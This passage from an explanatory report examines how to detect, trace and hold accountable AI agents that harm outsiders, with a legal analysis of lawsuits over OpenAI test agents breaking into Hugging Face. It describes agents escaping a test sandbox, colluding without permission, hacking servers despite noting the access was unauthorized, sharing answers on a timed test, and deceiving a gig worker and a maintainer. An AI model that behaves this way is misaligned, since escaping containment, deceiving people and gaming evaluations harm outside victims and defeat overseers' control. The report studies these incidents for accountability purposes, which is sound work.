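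Detection is expensive and imprecise. Bot Mutiny notes that the Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that bots had driven a 50% rise in its bandwidth use since 2024. Strict traffic limits can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Wikimedia warns in a presentation on bots that measures against problematic ones can affect everyone who reuses its content, including many researchers. It expects heavy users to help pay for its infrastructure according to their use, and sells them a separate service. An experimenter whose agents will send millions of queries should arrange paid access beforehand or use a downloaded copy of the data.

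Labels would make agents much easier to detect. The foundation asks AI companies, at a minimum, to run systems that website owners can easily identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. Platforms can help by offering a type of account for agents, as GitHub does, and by showing the label to everyone who receives a message from one. But operators may not cooperate if a site uses labels only to block agents, as the dispute over Comet shows. Platforms that want labels should let labelled agents do something useful, even if it is only reading public pages at a modest speed.

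When a platform finds that an agent has deceived or attacked its users, it should tell them. It knows which accounts the agent dealt with, which is why GitHub could help AISI warn people in July. But a platform cannot warn anyone about activity it has missed, and the developer may know more. Thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers on a timed test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, though unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

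Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteer researchers soon found more sites where such agents had gathered. OpenAI has since begun reviewing 50 petabytes of records, which it says costs more than $500,000 a day, and by early October it had notified a sixth Australian government site. Only the company that ran the agents could do such a search, so it should not wait for the owners of affected websites to discover the problem.

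A platform's simplest duty is to remove false accounts and harmful posts quickly, but it should keep a private copy of the evidence. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had deleted its virtual machine, so deleting the agent's accounts too would have left investigators with even less evidence.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

A platform usually knows only the email address and internet connection behind an account, and either may fail to identify the person running it. The company that hosts the agent's model knows which customer is paying for it but can't see what the agent does on other people's websites. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated the attack while OpenAI separately investigated odd behaviour in its test. Hugging Face couldn't learn whose agents they were until the two companies connected their findings.

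Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to join the two halves of the evidence:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive marker, for example an unusual reference code, in something the agent is about to read.
3. It notes when the agent reads the marker and asks model companies to search their records for a few minutes either side.
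4. A company that finds the marker can identify the customer's account. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account or respond to a legal request for the customer's details.

When the operator was not trying to hide, the researchers recovered every code they placed in test conversations and in the web pages of simulated hacking challenges. Ordinary web software sometimes strips out a code before the model sees the page, so the authorised body has to put the code in visible text.

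A determined operator can destroy such codes by having software rewrite everything the agent reads. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and topic or a web page's layout and style. The model company looks for sessions that contain most of the chosen features. The table gives results for combinations of five features.

| What the agent was doing | Marked sessions found | Found when the operator knew the possible features and removed them | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
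|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Attempting hacking challenges | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The error rates in the last column are the most serious problem. If a company were hosting 10,000 conversations at the time, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. With nine features and a stricter threshold, the error rate for conversations drops to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. These results are good enough to produce a list of accounts to examine, but not to suspend anyone automatically. Chocron and colleagues want companies to accept requests only from authorised bodies, record every search and review matches before acting.

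The experiments have other weaknesses. The conversations were synthetic, and the estimate of false matches for hacking rests on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. No model company has used the system on real customers. The system also cannot trace an agent whose operator runs a downloaded model on their own computer, and the details of any account it does find may be false.

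Even the simple version could have helped Shambaugh. The agent in his case read replies on GitHub, so GitHub's staff could have put a code in one and asked the main model companies to look for it. The operator was switching between several companies' models, so GitHub might have had to ask all of them, but the operator does not seem to have been filtering what the agent read. A search might have taken hours, whereas Shambaugh waited six days for an anonymous statement. Experimenters who are willing to be identified can make such a search unnecessary by signing the agent's messages, as the AI Village did.

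### Notice and a way to object

Finding the responsible person helps a victim only if that person has to respond. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what a reader could learn from 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but the documents rarely connected those effects to any procedure for notifying those affected or letting them object.

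Of the 63 documents, 37 clearly described logs or other records of what the agent did. Developers use these records to find faults, but outsiders usually can't see them and may not know that an agent was involved. Two documents clearly explained how to undo or repair an agent's action, and one described a clear way to challenge an action. That one was a general guide to designing AI that people can contest, not a description of a working agent.

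These counts cover only complaint procedures that appear in public documents, so they may miss some that companies have. However, a procedure the public cannot find is of little use to someone who never signed up for the agent. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents for their technical detail, not at random, and they report no independent check of the main coder's judgements.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest that such a person needs to know what the agent did that involved them, on whose authority it acted, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. They would attach the same ID number to the notice and to the agent's internal record, so that staff could find the event without making the victim reconstruct it. The victim would not need to see the whole record, which might contain other people's private information.

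The experimenter should write this notice, because only they can explain the experiment. The platform can deliver it when the experimenter has no address for the person, and can accept complaints when the experimenter does not answer. It should also accept complaints from people without accounts, since an agent can email someone who has never used the service it sends from. After the GPT-4 test, ARC Evals would have had to write the message telling the worker who "Mary" was, but TaskRabbit could have passed it on.

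## Whether liability law reaches harm done during testing

Someone harmed by an AI agent may be able to sue if they complain and get no satisfactory answer. Liability law has no general exception for tests. The rules on carelessness and hacking cover what people do inside a laboratory as much as outside it. The rules on defective products usually apply only after a company has put a product on the market, so they tend not to cover unreleased models running without safeguard filters, which are probably the most dangerous kind.

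Two lawsuits in California may show how far these rules go. Both concern the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026.

### The decisions behind the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test without the filters it uses in its products because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. It relied on a closed environment to keep the agents off the internet. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and most of what followed came from agents stuck on those tasks.

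The company had several chances to stop:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service the agents used. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
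- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its agents, and on 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. California's later complaint alleges instead that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In both versions, Hugging Face noticed the attack days before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out.

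The decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to defend, because staff had just found a serious breach in the environment meant to contain the agents. In OpenAI's favour, the leaders handling the breach did not understand that agents had been cooperating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. That makes the decision easier to understand, but a company that tests dangerous models is responsible for making sure its teams pass on warnings.

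Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been communicating without permission joined the attack. They mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, and some joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 long transcripts. They did not cover the incidents during training in May or how OpenAI handled its own inquiry. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and when, which matters a great deal in court.

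### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites CNBC's view that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

The lawsuit's main claim is that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes three alleged violations: that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused something else to do so, that it took or used data from them, and that it introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code.

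Under section 502, only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it violates some other law. LASST separately claims that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, whether or not it violated another law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI was "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", meaning that it left everyone else to bear them.

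A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. Its claim has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can rely on staff time it spent responding to a threat to its mission, provided the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work.

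LASST wants court orders and legal fees but not damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide. One of the proposed orders would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. Because of the word "knowingly", this order would not have covered the July attack if OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. LASST also requests an order against unfair practices, which could do more because a court could use it to regulate how OpenAI runs its tests.

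OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". If it tries to have the case dismissed, it will probably challenge the claims that LASST was injured and that OpenAI acted knowingly.

### People v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state does not have to show that it lost money, and it chose claims that do not require proof that OpenAI knowingly entered anyone's computer.

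One claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state adds that the company has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That number does not measure how serious each incident was, but it makes the attack hard to describe as a freak accident.

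States have stretched public nuisance, an old legal claim, to cover modern industries, with mixed results. A California appeals court upheld the claim against former makers of lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), requiring proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over opioids. California's case against OpenAI is closer to the lead-paint case in one way, since OpenAI had warned for years about AI-powered cyberattacks. But lead paint was in thousands of homes, and the hacking of one company does not by itself affect a considerable number of people, so the state needs the other incidents to establish a danger to the public.

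The other claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public. The state alleges that the company promised secure test environments and constant oversight but did not follow its own policies. Companies can be liable for misleading statements even if nobody has hacked anything. But this kind of claim depends on a broken promise, so a developer that promised nothing about its tests could expose strangers to the same danger without facing such a claim.

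Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, repayment of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each misleading communication, as California courts did in a surgical mesh case where Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

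The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by withholding details of the full range of incidents and answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If true, this is a failure of accountability even if every legal claim fails, because outsiders can learn about most of these incidents only from the company.

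OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory faces. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks of real systems during testing. Competitors' conduct is evidence of what ordinary care requires, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, the court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

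Both cases are at an early stage, and the complaints contain only allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer to the state was not yet due in early December.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in August. A group of states argues that the company failed to test its technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida had already sued in June over the safety of ChatGPT, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

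### The autonomy defence

OpenAI has described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". In court, this would become the defence that the agents acted autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars that defence.

Under the text of *AB 316* reproduced by GovBuddy, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers developers, experimenters, and anyone who adapts a model for a particular purpose. It makes no exception for research or unreleased models.

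The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains the difficulty legislators were responding to. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable and whether somebody was to blame, but AI can behave in ways its makers cannot foresee. This is the legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. Defendants had also begun to blame the AI itself. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, Air Canada unsuccessfully argued before a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for the wrong information it had given a passenger.

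The California law bars one defence, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. After amendments in the state Senate, the law expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. OpenAI may not argue that it isn't liable because the agents did it, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agents would get out. These arguments are similar enough that judges will have to decide, case by case, whether a defendant is making a permitted argument or rewording the forbidden one.

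A sensible way to draw the line would be to look at the decisions of the people involved. Evidence about which warnings OpenAI received, what it knew about its environment and how other laboratories contain their agents helps establish whether the harm was foreseeable. An agent's cleverness, stubbornness or initiative is relevant only if it shows that careful people would have been surprised.

The law's reference to harm "to the plaintiff" could matter in LASST's case because LASST lost staff time, but the agents did not touch its computers. OpenAI might argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face, and that LASST lost the time because of its own decisions. The law permits this argument because it is about causation.

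### What a company knows when its agent acts

LASST also has to prove that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face "knowingly". Section 1714.46 doesn't help LASST much with this, because a defendant who says "we did not know" is disputing something the plaintiff must prove rather than raising a defence based on the AI's autonomy.

It should be easier to attribute the access to OpenAI. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated an AI agent as a tool of the person using it, and OpenAI was using its own agents on its own machines. But someone can cause a tool to do something without knowing that the tool is doing it.

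LASST offers two ways to show that the company had knowledge. One relies on the agents, several of which recognised that they were attacking an outsider. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The law would usually treat a company as knowing this if an employee had written it, but courts have no settled rule for attributing an AI agent's reasoning to the company. Section 502 makes parents answer in civil cases for their children's computer crimes, but it contains no similar rule for software.

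A court could extend the rule for employees to agents. That would help victims, since an agent's reasoning is often the best evidence of what it was doing. But it would also give companies a reason to prefer models that never write down their doubts, even though a person monitoring the run needs to see them.

The other route to liability is through OpenAI's staff. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

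On the public facts, OpenAI looks more careless than wilfully blind. On 27 June, responders looked into the alert and misjudged it. On 5 July, staff investigated and took the compromised service offline. Nobody is known to have avoided finding out where the agents had gone. Internal messages could change this assessment, for example if they showed that a manager had said the agents were probably on other companies' systems and told colleagues not to check.

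The warnings were also spread across different people. One team saw the agents on the internet in May, another handled the alert in June, and the leaders who responded in July did not understand what the first team had seen. Some American courts have let a jury combine what different employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but others refuse to do so when a claim requires a guilty state of mind. If courts never combine employees' knowledge, a company benefits from keeping its teams poorly informed.

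A court would also have to decide how specific the knowledge must be. Few engineers could have known on 7 July that agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. It might be enough that they were practically certain the agents would enter somebody's system without permission, but probably not that they only thought this was possible, which any careful tester of hacking skills should assume.

The requirement therefore works rather like the "one free bite" rule for dogs, giving a company considerable protection the first time its agents attack an outsider and much less after that. OpenAI could not easily claim ignorance if it ran the same test again in the same conditions, and an organisation that has admitted losing control more than 80 times has a much weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

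### Four victims and the claims open to them

The people and organisations that agents have harmed would have very different chances in court. The table covers a recipient of one of the AI Village's Christmas emails, the TaskRabbit worker who believed GPT-4 was a person with poor eyesight, the maintainer Mythos 5 tried to deceive during AISI's test, and Hugging Face.

| Law | Email recipient | Deceived gig worker | Open-source maintainer | Hacked company |
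|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No, because lost minutes and annoyance are not enough | No, because the worker was paid and unhurt | Only if the malicious code had caused damage | Possible, though some losses may not count |
| Fraud | No false statement | False statement, but no loss | False identities, but the maintainer refused the code | Poor fit |
| US anti-spam law | No, because the email was not commercial | No | No | No |
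| Data protection | Possible against an experimenter in the EU or Britain | Unlikely | Possible, with proof of harm | Mainly protects the people whose data the agent took |
| US computer-misuse law | No | No | Only if the code had got into a computer | Yes, if the intruder had the required knowledge or intent |
| British computer-misuse law | No | No | A crime only if a person knew the act was unauthorised | The same |
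| EU product liability | No | No | Only for certain kinds of damage | No, because companies cannot claim |

Negligence is the most general of these claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises California's version, under which people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The plaintiff must show a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and a resulting harm that the law recognises.

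Most victims of agents fail on the last point. Courts generally do not award damages for annoyance alone, and they are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not follow from an injury or damaged property. For example, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they lost when residents moved away.

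This rule could cause trouble even for Hugging Face, because investigating a break-in and replacing passwords costs money without necessarily damaging anything physical. Otherwise its case would be strong. OpenAI found afterwards that the automatic reviewer it uses with its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. A reviewer that only watched and raised alarms need not have changed what the test measured, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had to choose between safety and an accurate result. (California does not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness, so OpenAI's reforms should not count against it.)

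The precedent for recipients of unwanted email is especially discouraging. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six critical messages to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. Intel argued that this interfered with its property and wasted employees' time. California's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the emails had not damaged or slowed the computers. The ruling makes it unlikely that Rob Pike could recover for a single unwanted email.

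The federal anti-spam law, CAN-SPAM, covers messages whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, so it does not cover a thank-you note. The Village's autumn emails were promotional, but a charity that was not selling anything could argue that they were not commercial. Ordinary recipients cannot sue under CAN-SPAM in any case, because only federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce it. The law would apply more naturally to a commercial service like iLands, depending on what its agents were offering.

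European data protection law gives individuals more protection. An address that identifies someone is personal data, so an experimenter in the EU or Britain needs a lawful reason to use it and must normally tell the person where it came from. A person can claim compensation for distress, however minor, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that they must prove actual damage. The rules apply to organisations elsewhere mainly when they offer goods or services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. They would probably not apply to an American charity thanking an American programmer, and the United States has no comparable general federal law.

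The TaskRabbit worker has a stronger case than LASST on the knowledge element of fraud, because a researcher sent the lie knowing it was false. But fraud also requires a financial loss, and losing the chance to refuse does not count as one.

The maintainer avoided damage by being careful, so has little to claim for. If the malicious code had wrecked the maintainer's computer, it might also have been difficult to find a court to hear the case. British law allows people to sue the government for negligence, but someone living in the United States would have trouble suing AISI in an American court. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American sued Ethiopia for allegedly spying on his computer. He lost because foreign governments are immune from such claims unless the whole wrong takes place on American soil.

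Computer-misuse law is a better fit for a hacked company, but it requires intent or knowledge in both the United States and Britain. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access and expressly excludes civil claims for negligent software design. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access or act is unauthorised. It also creates only criminal offences, so a victim seeking compensation has to rely on another law. On the published facts, nobody at AISI had the necessary knowledge of what Mythos 5 was doing.

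The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It also helps claimants obtain evidence and allows courts to presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds it. But the directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and their claims can cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data, but not property or data used only for work.

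None of the four victims would meet these conditions. A maintainer whose family photographs were destroyed might meet them in future, if the agent ran on a model that was already for sale. The unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would fall outside the directive unless the company's internal use counted as putting it into service. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that European incident-reporting rules may not cover that model either. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, so people harmed by an unreleased model mostly have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

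### Small harms and silent victims

A class action would not solve the problem of small harms, because it only combines individual claims, and 200 email recipients who each have no claim would still have none as a group. Legislators could change this by entitling each recipient to a fixed sum. American telephone law gives people at least $500 for each unlawful automated call, without requiring proof of loss. A similar rule for agents' messages would give experimenters a reason to limit how many their agents send, although $500 would be excessive for a single polite and clearly labelled email. A smaller sum, payable only when an agent writes again after the recipient objects, would be fairer.

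Hugging Face suffered a serious harm and could bring a claim under section 502, but it has not joined either lawsuit. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that the company had asked OpenAI for $100 million and full records of what the agents did, but had not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the nonprofit went ahead partly because Hugging Face was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons".

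He did not list these, but some are easy to imagine. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face and a powerful company in the same industry. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's security in detail. A company may reasonably decide that a private settlement or public goodwill is worth more. Hugging Face can still change its mind, because section 502 gives victims three years to sue.

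If Hugging Face, the main victim, does not sue, the public may not see OpenAI's internal messages. Only a trial or an official investigation is likely to force OpenAI to produce them under oath, and a private settlement could keep them secret. LASST and California are trying to do what a Hugging Face lawsuit would do, but their claims are less direct. A judge could dismiss LASST's case without deciding whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

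### How courts divide fault

When several defendants contributed to a harm, a jury or judge usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. No formula sets these percentages, which reflect how careless each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. Legal rules then determine who pays if one defendant cannot.

Suppose a student's agent wipes a graphic designer's computer, causing $100,000 in lost work. A jury finds the student 60% at fault for running the agent without limits and the model's developer 30% at fault for ignoring a known tendency to delete files. It assigns the remaining 10% to the designer, who kept no backups. The designer can claim $90,000, but the student has no money.

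In California, each defendant is liable for the victim's entire financial loss, minus the victim's own share. The developer would therefore pay $90,000 and could try to recover $60,000 from the student. English law would produce much the same result. In American states that make each defendant pay only its own share, the developer would pay $30,000, and the designer would bear the other $70,000. California also limits each defendant to its own share for harms such as pain and distress.

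The developer pays only if a court has found it at fault, though paying three times its share may seem harsh. If each party owed only its own share, the designer would bear the loss the student couldn't pay for, despite having had far less to do with the accident. The California rule also gives developers a reason to ask whether the people running their most dangerous models have insurance.

A defendant might try to assign part of the fault to the agent. Section 1714.46 preserves evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and a creative lawyer could argue that an AI is an entity. If a jury assigned the agent 50% of the fault, the plaintiff could lose half of any award for distress, since the agent has no money to pay it. Courts should reject this argument because it would bring back the autonomy defence in partial form.

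OpenAI was the experimenter, the hosting organisation and the developer, so it has fewer parties to share the blame with than most defendants would. It could point to the makers of the software that failed to contain the agents, and to weaknesses in Hugging Face's security. The second argument would justify at most a small reduction in OpenAI's liability, because Hugging Face had to protect itself against criminals but had not agreed to be the last barrier around another company's experiment.

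In AISI's case, the institute and Anthropic could each have been liable to a victim for the full damages. Any contract between them might then have determined who ultimately paid, regardless of the share of responsibility a court assigned to each.
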